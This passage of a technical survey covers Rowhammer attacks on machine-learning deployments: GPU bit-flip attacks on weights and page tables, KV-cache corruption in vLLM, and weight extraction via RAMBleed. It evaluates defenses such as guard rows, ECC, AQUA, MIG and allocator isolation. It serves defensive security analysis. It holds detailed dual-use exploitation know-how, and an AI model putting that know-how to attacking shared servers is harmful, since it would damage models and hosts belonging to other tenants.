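| Worst slowdown under attack | 11 times | 3 times |
| SRAM | 2.4 MB | 41 KB |
| DRAM set aside | 0% | 1.1% |

The slowdown of Randomized Row-Swap depends heavily on the workloads. Saileshwar and colleagues found a slowdown of only 4.5% at a threshold of 1,200, using a different simulator and many programs that rarely reopen the same row. AQUA's advantage is still convincing, because it moves rows less often and each move copies one row instead of two. Its average slowdown grows to 6.8% at a threshold of 500.

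For a model server, AQUA is a better design than DNN-Defender if a manufacturer is going to change the memory controller anyway. It also protects page tables, libraries and any weights that a ranking missed. The activation counters add 396 KB of SRAM per rank with the standard method, or about 30 KB with a newer one that keeps most counts in DRAM. The main risk is that an attacker could trigger moves to slow down every program on the server.

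### What a sensitivity ranking misses

The ranking of weight rows by sensitivity depends on the attack used to produce it. DNN-Defender searches for flips that reduce overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor attack such as OneFlip searches for a flip that leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so the two can easily select different bits. A defender would have to run a separate search for each type of attack and protect all the rows found, and would still have no protection against a new type.

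CoarseHammer exposes a more basic gap, because its targets aren't among the 8-bit weights that these searches usually rank. Abumandour and colleagues note that most defenses for model parameters cover only the weights. One earlier defense left out biases and normalization parameters on the assumption that they were too small for Rowhammer to hit. Shuffling doesn't help much either. HammerDodger reorders the biases, but they stay in the same small group, and flipping a bit in almost any of them helps the attacker.

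These parameters form groups small enough for a defender to protect in full, so there is little reason to rank their bits. A search could still include them. Abumandour and colleagues cite SBFA, an attack on 8-bit language models that already searches biases and normalization weights. Protecting all of these parameters is also less likely to become outdated if the model changes. In tests, fine-tuning six classifiers for 50 epochs changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, which could make an earlier ranking out of date, but fine-tuning doesn't change which parameters the model stores at high precision.

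The memory involved is tiny. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vulnerable high-precision parameters occupy an average of 227 pages:

$$227 \times 4\ \text{KiB} = 908\ \text{KiB} \approx 0.89\ \text{MiB}$$

That is about 0.03% of the pages in the 8-bit model. The following estimates are calculations, and nobody has tested the result as a defense.

On a system with 256 KiB global rows, the 227 pages would fit in four global rows, so each bank would have four sensitive rows. If the loader scattered the pages instead, each could lie in a different global row, giving each bank up to 227 sensitive rows. The table gives the share of a bank's time that DNN-Defender's swaps would take.

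| Layout | Sensitive rows per bank | Threshold of 4,800 | Threshold of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packed together | 4 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Fully scattered | 227 | 22% | Over the limit of 166 |

Packing the parameters together is therefore the most useful step, and it only requires changing the loader. An operator could then surround them with a few megabytes of guard rows and wouldn't need DNN-Defender's hardware.

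Software could also recharge the packed rows, since reading any part of a row from DRAM recharges the whole row. With 32 banks, a program would have to make 128 reads every 216 microseconds, all bypassing the processor's cache. At 100 nanoseconds each, these reads would take about 6% of one processor core's time. But the operating system can easily pause a program for longer than 216 microseconds, and the rows would be unprotected until the program resumed, so guard rows are the safer choice.

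Either method would leave the 8-bit weights exposed. Random flips in these weights seldom ruin a model, so an attacker without precise control would gain little by targeting them. An attacker who knows the weights and can place exact flips could still damage the model, so the operator would also need to protect the highest-ranked 8-bit rows or isolate the whole model.

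## Weight placement in GPU memory

Most large models run on GPUs, which keep the weights in their own DRAM. Linux's page allocator doesn't manage that memory, so Siloz, Citadel and reserved huge pages can't control where the weights go. On NVIDIA GPUs, the driver controls their placement.

### How a GPU places weights

When a program requests GPU memory, the driver picks a physical location and records it in page tables, which are also in the card's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) modified the driver to see what it chose. Ordinary requests get 2 MB pages. Programs can get 64 KB and 4 KB pages only through unified memory, which moves data automatically between the card and main memory. The driver soon merges most of these smaller pages into 2 MB pages. One 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights.

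Requesting memory from the driver is slow, so machine learning frameworks use caching allocators, which take large blocks from the driver and hand out pieces of them. PyTorch's allocator keeps freed blocks for later use by the same process. The RAPIDS Memory Manager, a library that some GPU programs use instead, reuses freed memory immediately and can allocate it in multiples of 256 bytes. A framework can leave gaps inside its own memory, but only the driver can control which processes' pages are next to that memory.

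The size of the pages gives weights no protection. On the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, each row holds 2 KB in one bank. With 384 banks, a global row is

$$384 \times 2\ \text{KB} = 768\ \text{KB}$$

A 2 MB page covers about 2.7 global rows, and neighboring pages often share a row. Even if hammering a row disturbs only the rows directly next to it (a blast radius of one), a program that owns the pages on either side can target every part of the page.

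### GPUHammer: one flip in a 16-bit weight

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They assumed that the attacker and the victim share an RTX A6000 through time slicing, in which programs take turns using the processor. A turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, or about 11 of the card's 23-millisecond refresh periods. Each program's data stays in memory between turns, so the attacker can hammer the weights while the model is idle. They also assumed that error-correcting memory (ECC) was off, as it is by default on these cards.

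The researchers found eight flippable cells in four banks. To place weights on one of these cells, the attacker allocated a large region of memory and freed the piece that contained the cell. RAPIDS then allocated that piece to the victim's PyTorch model. RAPIDS normally manages memory inside a single process, so this method applies most directly where one allocator serves both tenants. The driver waits longer than RAPIDS to reuse freed memory, and the researchers left placing weights through it to future work.

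A 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits. Flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by $2^{16}$, so 0.75 becomes 49,152. The researchers moved each model to 50 random positions relative to the flippable cell and reported the worst result. The table gives the figures for one of the two cells that hit the top exponent bit.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy before | After one flip |
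| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG-16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

After the attacker had tried eight of the 50 positions, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average. But two of the four cells tested held mantissa bits, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the eight cells held the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

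These results also show why shuffling weights would do little against such a cell. A 16-bit weight always starts at an even byte address, so the cell holds the same bit position of whichever weight is stored there. If that position is the top exponent bit, any weight stored there is at risk, so the defender has to leave the location empty or prevent attackers from accessing the neighboring rows.

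### The 2026 attacks

Four attacks followed in 2026, all targeting the card's page tables. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) tested 25 cards. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) attacked the page directory, a higher level of the same tables, and caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware. *GPUBreach* used 34 flips from six banks of an A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues) then found far more flips by opening aggressor rows much more often than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in defense.

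| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB | What the flips hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | 16 | Weights |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 on the A6000 | Page directory |
| GPUBreach | One RTX A6000 | 45 | Page tables |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 233 to 4,051 | Page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Page tables |

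As in main memory, guard rows around the weights don't stop an attacker who corrupts their own page tables, because the attacker can then change the weights without hammering them.

The attacker can also change the code instead of the weights. In the GPUBreach tests, Lin and colleagues disabled one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The attack resembles FrameFlip, but it is harder to detect because users can't normally inspect the code in GPU memory.

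An attacker can reach the rest of the computer from the graphics card. GDDRHammer and GeForge did this with the IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach gained full control of the machine even with the IOMMU on, because NVIDIA's driver trusted data in memory the card could still write to.

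### What GPUThor means for error correction

ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, which caused only single flips. On these cards it appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes, with the same limits as ECC in main memory. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3–10% in GPUHammer's measurements.

GPUThor causes so many flips that some fall within the same 16 bytes. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 pairs and two triples in four banks on each of four cards. They could turn ECC on only for their own A6000, because the cloud provider didn't allow it on the other three. With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it missed.

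For a model server, the two kinds of error have very different results:

| Flips in the same 16 bytes | What ECC does | Effect on a running model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Corrects the bit | None |
| 2 | Reports an error | The card stops all programs and needs a reset |
| 3 | "Corrects" the wrong bit | The model carries on with four wrong bits |

Double flips mainly let an attacker take the service down. The A6000 crashed about once an hour, and a cloud server can take about 20 minutes to recover, so a persistent attacker could keep the model offline 23% of the time.

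The triple flip is more worrying for accuracy, but a single case across four tested banks, out of 384 on the card, is little evidence of how often it happens. The attacker would also have to get weights placed at the vulnerable location, with at least one of the wrong bits in a harmful position. ECC therefore still makes it much harder to damage weights directly.

ECC is a much weaker defense for page tables. Lin and colleagues used the triple flip to take over the machine with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked, because programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after the card detects the error, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable flips without triggering crashes took about four days. Once an attacker controls the page tables, ECC no longer protects the weights, because the card computes new check bits for whatever the attacker writes.

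An administrator can watch for sudden increases in corrected errors. This would probably expose a careless attacker, but Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error count largely stops rising after a few thousand errors.

### Guard rows and separate row ranges

The GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor papers suggest placement defenses but don't test any on a GPU. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that guard rows and designs like Siloz could work "with NVIDIA driver support", and the GPUBreach paper adds Citadel and Copy-on-Flip to that list. The overheads below are calculations for an A6000.

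Weights in GPU memory need many guard rows on each side because row numbers don't reliably indicate physical distance. Hu and colleagues found that aggressor rows could flip bits in rows numbered up to 15 away, although these rows were probably close to the aggressors on the chip. In a preliminary scan of more than 100 rows, they saw no flips beyond a distance of 20. A guard region of 20 global rows takes up 15 MB, so the driver would have to leave eight 2 MB pages empty at each end of the weights.

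A 16 GiB model in one contiguous block would need 32 MB of guard pages, about 0.2% of the total. If the driver scattered the model in single pages, with 16 MB of guard pages between neighboring ones, the guard pages would take up 89% of the memory.

An operator might get some of this protection without a new driver by having the server claim most of the card's memory in one allocation at startup and keep weights away from both ends of it. In the GPUHammer tests, allocations of 47 GB covered the same physical memory each time, and later work found that large allocations are physically contiguous when one tenant uses the card. But the driver hides physical addresses, so the operator would need a modified driver or a debugging tool to check the layout. The page tables would also remain exposed.

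Giving each tenant a separate range of rows would require the driver to track which tenant owns each range and never allocate its pages to another tenant. Four tenants on an A6000 would need three 16 MB gaps between their ranges, or 0.1% of the card's memory. Unused space within the ranges would waste more. If each tenant had 12 GB and ran an 8 GB model, a third of the card's memory would be unused and unavailable to the others.

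Using subarray boundaries instead of gaps, as Siloz does, would first require a map of the subarrays in GDDR6 chips. The GPUHammer paper gives only indirect evidence about them. Cells in one bank flipped in opposite directions, which suggests that the bank has several subarrays of different types. Hu and colleagues warn that any isolation scheme must account for the irregular row order, which they only partly worked out.

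### Excluding flippable pages

Vulnerability-aware allocation looked practical when researchers knew of only a few flips per gigabyte. A gigabyte has 512 pages of 2 MB. If a card has $F$ flippable cells per gigabyte, spread evenly at random, the share of pages without any is about

$$e^{-F/512}$$

| Flips found on RTX A6000s | Flips per GB | Average per 2 MB page | Clean pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
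| GPUHammer | 16 | 0.03 | 97% |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 0.09 | 92% |
| GDDRHammer, average of 16 cards | 1,032 | 2.0 | 13% |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 224 | Practically none |

The rows describe different individual cards, and the cells that flip on real cards may cluster, which would leave more clean pages. But the differences are too large for this to change the conclusion. If an operator had tested a card with GPUHammer's method and excluded the 3% of pages it identified, the remaining pages would still contain almost all the cells that GPUThor can flip.

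Excluding only the vulnerable cells that hold top exponent bits would not make the approach work. Each 16-bit weight has one such bit, so a page on GPUThor's A6000 would still have about 14 of these cells.

Smaller pages would leave more usable memory. With 4 KB pages, about 65% would be clean at the same density. But the driver doesn't let programs choose the page size, and it merges small pages into larger ones. NVIDIA would have to change both behaviors, and address translation would probably slow down.

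Testing would also take a long time. GPUBreach reports hammering each bank for about three hours. At that rate, one pass over 384 banks would take 48 days, or eight days if the operator hammered six banks at once.

The cards already exclude rows in a limited way. After an error that ECC can't correct, the card replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has only eight spare rows, though, and GPUThor found an average of 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000. Its ECC tests used up one bank's spares within 18 hours.

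### Randomized reuse

GPUHammer (Lin et al.) suggests two forms of randomization. The framework's allocator could delay reusing freed memory or reuse it in random order, which would make steering weights into vulnerable rows less reliable but increase memory use. The driver could also give each program a different set of physical pages every time it runs, so that an attacker's map of the rows would go out of date.

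The second idea is now much less useful. In 2025, mapping the rows of one bank took four hours, which made the work slow to repeat. GPUThor needs to map only a few dozen rows because flippable cells are common, and it finds a usable flip on each of its four cards in about a minute, including the mapping.

Random reuse has the same weakness as random placement in main memory, but to a greater degree. If every 2 MB page has about 14 flippable cells under top exponent bits, an attacker who only wants to ruin a 16-bit model doesn't need to control where the weights are placed. They only need memory next to the model and a way to hammer it. Of the 379 flips that Hu and colleagues found in their four-bank test, 347 turned a 0 into a 1, which is the harmful direction. The GPUThor team didn't test this attack on weights, so this is an inference from the density of flips. It suggests that separating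 tenants would protect weights better than shuffling them.

### Separate memory for page tables

NVIDIA's driver already keeps page tables away from other data at first. GPUBreach measured a gap of 64 to 128 MB, and Hu and colleagues measured one of about 270 MB. The separation fails when a program creates enough page tables to fill the original area, because the driver then puts new ones among ordinary pages.

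The straightforward fix is a fixed area that page tables can never leave. With 2 MB pages, mapping all 48 GB of an A6000 takes 24,576 entries of 16 bytes, or 384 KB. If every page were 4 KB, the last level of tables would take

$$\frac{48\ \text{GB}}{4\ \text{KB}} \times 8\ \text{bytes} = 96\ \text{MB}$$

or 0.2% of the card. The area would need guard rows at its edges, which adds another 32 MB. Programs can map the same memory many times, so the driver would also have to refuse new mappings once the area was full. A few unusual programs might fail as a result.

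An attack like PThammer would still be possible in theory, but Lin and colleagues expect it to be harder on GPUs, whose memory takes longer to respond.

Another proposed defense is to restrict small pages or turn off unified memory. GPUBreach needs about 1 GB of data to fill one 2 MB block with page tables when it uses 4 KB pages, but would need 256 GB with 2 MB pages, more than the card has. These restrictions would slow down or break programs that depend on unified memory, and they wouldn't stop GDDRHammer, in which Hu and colleagues filled the page-table area using ordinary 2 MB pages by mapping the same memory repeatedly. A fixed page-table area is therefore the better defense, and probably the most useful single change NVIDIA could make to the driver, because it would protect weights, library code and the host computer from the page-table attacks.

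### Sharing a card between tenants

Until the driver can separate tenants by row, the operator's main choice is how to share the card.

| Arrangement | Where tenants' data lies | Protection from another tenant's hammering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time slicing | In the same banks | None |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs programs side by side | In the same banks | None |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | In separate memory channels | Strong by design, but untested |
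| One tenant per card | On separate cards | Complete for direct hammering |

Time slicing divides the processor's time but not the memory, so it is fine for running one operator's models together and a poor choice for customers who don't trust each other.

MIG divides the card's memory by channel, and each channel has its own banks, so no tenant has a row in the same bank as another tenant's weights. GPUHammer concludes that this blocks its attack but doesn't test it, and GPUBreach lists the effect of MIG on page-table attacks as unknown. MIG is also mainly a feature of server cards with stacked memory (HBM), so it does little for owners of the workstation cards on which the attacks work.

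Giving each tenant a whole card is the most reliable option for an RTX A6000. It is expensive for small models, since a 16 GB model would leave two thirds of the card unused. It protects only against people who have no access to the card. A user program that the tenant runs on the same card can still carry out GPUBreach and take over the host. If several tenants' containers share that host, the attacker could reach models on the other cards. Untrusted GPU code therefore needs its own virtual machine as well as its own card, with the IOMMU enabled.

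### NVIDIA's advice and other types of memory

NVIDIA's July 2025 security notice recommends turning on ECC and indicates that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell cards may be affected. After receiving the GPUThor results in April 2026, NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep them private until August 25, when it planned to publish another notice. Operators should check the newer notice before relying on the 2025 advice.

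Turning on ECC is still worthwhile for any card that holds weights, because it corrects the single-bit flips that cause most of the damage. However, customers who rent a card may not be able to enable ECC. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers supplied A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

All the GPU flips reported so far come from GDDR6 cards of the Ampere generation. Many other cards have shown none:

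| Memory | Cards without flips | Extent of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 laptop, A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | GPUThor on 1 GB of each |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | GPUThor on 1 GB |
| HBM2 | A30 | GPUThor on 1 GB |
| HBM2e | A100 | GPUHammer on four banks |

Hu and colleagues also found no flips on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards. They list the memory as GDDR6X, while the GPUThor paper lists it as GDDR6. If it is GDDR6, the memory type doesn't explain the absence of flips, and a better built-in defense is a more likely explanation.

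HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits flipped in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, compared with 12,300 for the weakest cell on the A6000. No successful attack on HBM through a GPU has been reported. The GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor papers have no test results for HBM3 or HBM3e, which newer data center cards use. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tried some GDDR7 cards without success, but none of those four papers includes a test of one.

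HBM3 and GDDR7 chips, like DDR5, correct some errors internally, so a test can miss single flips. The lack of observed flips on these cards is a good reason to prefer them for shared servers, but it doesn't justify skipping isolation. On the A6000, the number of known flips per gigabyte rose about 7,000-fold between GPUHammer and GPUThor, mostly because hammering techniques improved.

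## Attacks that remain inside the isolated region

Even if no outside program has a row close enough to hammer the weights, an attacker can run code inside the weights' own domain, make trusted software or hardware do the hammering, corrupt other data that the model needs, or read the weights instead of changing them.

### Hammering from within the same domain

Isolating allocators such as Citadel, by Saxena and colleagues, don't protect the weights from a script running in the same domain. Such scripts often run in a sandbox, which limits the instructions and memory they can use, but attacks on web browsers show that a sandbox doesn't prevent hammering.

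Gruss, Maurice and Mangard (2015) showed in *Rowhammer.js* that JavaScript on a web page can hammer memory even though it can't flush the processor's cache and doesn't know the physical addresses of its data. If a script reads enough other data that competes for the same places in the cache, the data it is hammering gets pushed out, and the next read of that data goes to DRAM. The researchers tested 18,293 access patterns to find ones that did this fast enough. Their script flipped bits on a laptop with default settings, but finding a useful flip could take hours, and the victim had to stay on the page the whole time.

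Browser attacks have since become much faster. In *Posthammer* (2025), de Ridder, Jattke and Razavi flipped bits from JavaScript on 17 of 28 DDR4 modules, while the better of two earlier techniques worked on 8. Posthammer makes the memory controller postpone refreshes, which weakens Target Row Refresh. Finding suitable flips on two modules took 7 and 11.4 minutes on average. The script could then read and write any memory in Firefox's own process. The researchers had no working hammering pattern for DDR5, but Meyer and colleagues have since found working patterns, so a browser version may follow.

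A script that gained this kind of access to a serving process could overwrite any weight without Rowhammer. Native plug-ins are even more dangerous because they can usually write to the process's memory without any attack.

Guard rows around the weights help if untrusted code in the same domain can't read the weights. They help less if several worker processes share one read-only copy, because a compromised worker that can't write to the copy can still flip bits in one row of weights by repeatedly reading an adjacent row.

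Customers may not need to run code on the server to attack it. In Throwhammer, the attacker was a remote client of memcached, a program that stores data for many clients in one process. According to VUSec, the research group behind the attack, a malicious client could run its own code on the server. The best defense is to deny customers access to network cards that give direct access to memory or, if customers need that access, to isolate the cards' buffers with ALIS.

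Nobody appears to have shown that ordinary inference requests can hammer memory. In the attack by Roy and colleagues, the attacker's own program hammers the memory.

The way language models read memory also makes hammering through requests unlikely. Suppose a model in main memory generates 50 words per second and reads all its weights once for each word. It reads them 3.2 times in a 64-millisecond refresh interval. An 8 KiB row holds 128 blocks of 64 bytes, so even if other traffic closed the row after every block, the number of activations would be only

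$$3.2 \times 128 \approx 410$$

This number is well below 1,740, the lowest measured threshold mentioned earlier. Serving more customers at once doesn't raise this number much, because their requests can share each pass through the weights.

This estimate covers only the weights, and other parts of a server could behave differently. Zhang and colleagues describe Nethammer, an attack that flips bits by sending a stream of network packets to a machine that bypasses its cache when handling them. *Exploring the Horizon* (Naseredini, 2023) cites evidence that programs with no malicious-looking code can hammer memory on some multiprocessor Intel servers because of how the hardware keeps the processors' caches consistent.

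### Limiting how fast untrusted code reads memory

The safest approach is to move untrusted code into its own domain. If that code must share a domain with the weights, the operator could limit how fast it reads memory, as Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues (2026) propose in *Memory Band-Aid*. The processor would cap the data each untrusted thread can fetch from each DRAM bank, so that the thread can't reach the Rowhammer threshold before the next refresh. The cap works wherever the data is stored. The model's own threads would be exempt because they need the full memory bandwidth.

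Current processors can only cap the total across all banks, so the cap has to be far stricter than necessary. On an AMD desktop processor, the lowest setting was strict enough to stop attacks with 19 aggressor rows on all ten DDR4 modules considered, and attacks with nine aggressor rows on nine of them. But at that setting, ordinary desktop programs took about 5.3 times as long. The researchers estimate that with a separate cap for each bank, the programs would take only 9.4% longer. The lowest setting on two Intel servers was too loose to stop either kind of attack.

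Fiedler and colleagues compared the access rates they measured with published thresholds, but didn't try to flip any bits. The lowest of those thresholds was about 7,000 activations per aggressor row, so a chip that flips after 1,740 would need a much stricter cap. Several threads might also combine their allowances to hammer one bank. The researchers point out that nobody has demonstrated this, but the lack of a demonstration is a weak basis for a security guarantee.

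### Making trusted hardware or software do the hammering

*PThammer* introduced hammering through page-table lookups. In tests on three DDR3 computers, the first bit flipped within 15 minutes on average. Each round of lookups took at most 1,400 processor cycles, and flips stopped only when a round took longer than about 1,500 to 1,600 cycles. The researchers expected the attack to work on DDR4 but did not test this.

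Keeping all page tables in one protected area can make this attack easier, because the tables are then next to each other. When the researchers packed page tables together to imitate CATT, they took over the machine after three bit flips.

Another defense, CTA, stores page tables at the highest physical addresses, in cells that can only flip from 1 to 0. A flip can only lower the address in a table entry, so the entry can't point to another page table, but it can still point to other kernel data. The researchers created 32,000 processes to fill memory with records of user permissions, and gained control after seven flips. They simulated this on an ordinary kernel because they couldn't get CTA's code. A corrupted entry could presumably also point to a page of weights.

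Citadel's planned page-table domains would block this attack by leaving the rows next to the tables empty. A server may need tens of thousands of these small domains, far more than it has subarray groups.

Siloz protects the nested page tables but leaves each guest's own page tables among the rest of its memory. A program could therefore still use PThammer to take over the virtual machine it runs in, including any model running there, but not another tenant's virtual machine.

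Besides page tables, a program can cause the system to read other kernel data by making system calls, which are requests for the kernel to do something on the program's behalf. Konoth and colleagues tried to hammer memory through system calls and found it too slow, but Naseredini lists a later attack called SyscallHammer. Any kernel data that programs can make the kernel read very often would therefore need guard rows too.

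Memory Band-Aid can count the kernel's work for an untrusted program toward that program's limit. The published kernel patch instead lifts the limit whenever the kernel is running, which would let the program use system calls to get around it.

### Corrupting what the weights depend on

An attacker can corrupt a model's outputs without changing any weights. FrameFlip does this by corrupting library code, and the GPU page-table attacks can redirect the model's memory accesses. One wrong bit in the serving process's page table could make the process read another program's data instead of a page of weights.

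The records that a program uses to manage its memory are also vulnerable. Throwhammer corrupted memcached's stored items and could then write anywhere in the program's memory. A model server's allocator keeps similar records, so a bit flip there could make the server overwrite its own weights, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this. Operators should protect these records along with the weights.

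Language models also depend on the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions, so vLLM, a popular program for running language models, computes the cache for that shared beginning once and reuses it for every customer. vLLM divides the cache into blocks that typically cover 16 tokens (words or pieces of words).

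Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured the effect of a single flipped bit in a shared block. They ran 2,400 trials with the language model Qwen3-8B, flipping the bits in software rather than by hammering. The cache used a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The table gives results for five of the 16 bit positions, with 150 trials each.

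| Flipped bit | Answers that changed | Trials where the output became gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 20% | 0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 43% | 0 |
| Sign bit | 46% | 0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54% | 24 |
| Top exponent bit | 92% | 127 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, the model almost always kept writing coherent text, so an operator couldn't spot the error without a clean answer for comparison. In 120 further trials, requests that began differently were unaffected. In 240 runs of 100 requests each, the corrupted block stayed in the cache and kept changing answers at about the same rate throughout.

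These results probably overstate the harm, because any difference in wording counts as a change. In one example, the model named oxygen instead of helium as a sample element. Unless the flip was in the top exponent bit, the changed answers were very similar in meaning to the originals. Yamamoto and Matsuura didn't measure how often correct answers became wrong. An attacker would also have little control over what changed.

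Nobody has used Rowhammer to corrupt a shared block. The closest precedent Yamamoto and Matsuura cite is CacheTrap, which targets the short-lived cache of a single request.

The proposed defense computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each block when the block is complete and checks the hash whenever a request reuses the block. If the hash doesn't match, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. In a test, the defense caught all 120 flips with no false alarms. It can miss a flip that happens after the check but before the GPU reads the block, or one in a new block whose hash isn't ready yet.

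The check didn't measurably slow the model, but the test machine handled only one request at a time, and its processor and GPU share the same memory. On a server with a separate GPU, each check has to copy about 2.25 MiB per block to main memory. Instructions of 2,000 tokens would fill 125 blocks, or about 281 MiB per request. Copying them would take about 12 milliseconds at 25 GB/s, plus the time to compute the hashes.

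The researchers sent vLLM's maintainers a patch in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. That judgment is reasonable when a service has the graphics card to itself, but less convincing when several tenants share a card with error correction off. vLLM keeps the whole KV cache in one buffer, so an operator who can put guard rows around the weights should include this buffer in the same region.

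### Reading the weights instead of changing them

Rowhammer can also reveal data, because whether a cell flips depends partly on its neighbors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cell that can flip from 1 to 0 if the cells above and below it hold 0, but not if both hold 1. Kwong, Genkin and colleagues used this effect in *RAMBleed* to read other programs' memory. The attacker finds such a cell in its own memory, gets the secret data placed in the neighboring rows and hammers those rows. Whether the cell flips suggests whether the neighboring bits are 0 (a flip) or 1 (no flip).

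The attack flips only the attacker's own bits, so the secret data doesn't change. Integrity checks on the weights or the KV cache therefore don't detect the attack, as Computerworld reports. Error-correcting memory doesn't stop it either, because the attacker doesn't need the flips to persist, as SecurityWeek explains.

*DeepSteal* (2021) applied this method to neural networks. After about 4,000 rounds against a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the attack had recovered over 90% of the weights' top bits, which give each weight's sign. It recovered 55–63% of the weights completely. If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 3.2 billion weights would take over a million rounds.

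An attacker who recovers enough of a private model's weights could also use them to plan an attack that changes weights, such as OneFlip, though a partial copy might make the attack less precise.

Guard rows and isolating allocators stop attackers from reading weights or flipping their bits, because both attacks need the attacker's memory to be close to the weights. Less predictable frame reuse also helps prevent reading, because RAMBleed uses the per-core list of free frames to position the secret data.

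Keeping weights off flippable frames doesn't help, because the flips occur in the attacker's frames. The operator would have to withhold flippable frames from every program, as B-CATT does. Recharging only the most sensitive weight rows doesn't help either, because the attacker's rows still lose charge.

Some defenses create a new way to spy on programs. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (2025) shows that an attacker can identify which websites someone visits from the delays a defense causes when it responds to heavy memory use. A design such as AQUA could have the same problem, because it moves rows and each move takes time. The delays would reveal something about a model's memory use but not the values of its weights. Guard rows don't react to memory use, so they cause no such delays.

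### Which defenses cover which attacks

The table covers main memory and assumes each defense works as designed. ColumnDisturb or the Ripple attack could weaken some entries marked "blocked" for guard rows, Siloz and Citadel.

| Defense | Another tenant hammers the weights | Code in the same domain hammers the weights | Page-table lookups do the hammering | Another tenant corrupts libraries or the KV cache | Another tenant reads the weights |
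| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private copies, no deduplication | Hindered: attacker has to steer private frames | Open: rows can still be neighbors | Open: page tables don't change | Hindered: only if libraries are private too | Open: RAMBleed works on private memory |
| Random frame reuse | Hindered: placement depends on luck | Hindered: placement depends on luck | Hindered: neighboring tables are harder to find | Hindered: placement depends on luck | Hindered: weights rarely land nearby |
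| Guard rows around the weights only | Blocked: no attacker row within reach | Hindered: fails if the code can read the weights | Open: page tables are outside | Open: this data is outside | Blocked: no attacker cell within reach |
| Siloz | Blocked: separate subarrays | Open: shared subarrays | Hindered: still works inside one virtual machine | Blocked: separate subarrays | Blocked: separate subarrays |
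| Citadel, with finished page-table domains | Blocked: guard rows between domains | Open: no guard rows within a domain | Blocked: guard rows around tables | Blocked: if domains share no files | Blocked: only guard rows within reach |
| Keeping weights off flippable frames | Hindered: tests miss some cells | Hindered: tests miss some cells | Open: tables can use flippable frames | Open: other data can use flippable frames | Open: flips occur in the attacker's frames |
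| Copy-on-Flip | Hindered: moves data after two errors | Hindered: moves data after two errors | Hindered: can't move some kernel pages | Hindered: can't move pinned memory | Hindered: frames can leak before retirement |
| DNN-Defender | Hindered: protects only ranked rows | Hindered: protects only ranked rows | Open: doesn't rank page tables | Open: doesn't rank this data | Open: doesn't recharge the attacker's rows |
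| AQUA | Blocked: moves busy rows in time | Blocked: ignores domain boundaries | Blocked: counts lookups too | Blocked: covers all data | Blocked: no flips to observe |
| Memory Band-Aid, with a cap for each bank | Hindered: threads might combine allowances | Hindered: threads might combine allowances | Hindered: threads might combine allowances | Hindered: patch exempts system calls | Hindered: threads might combine allowances |
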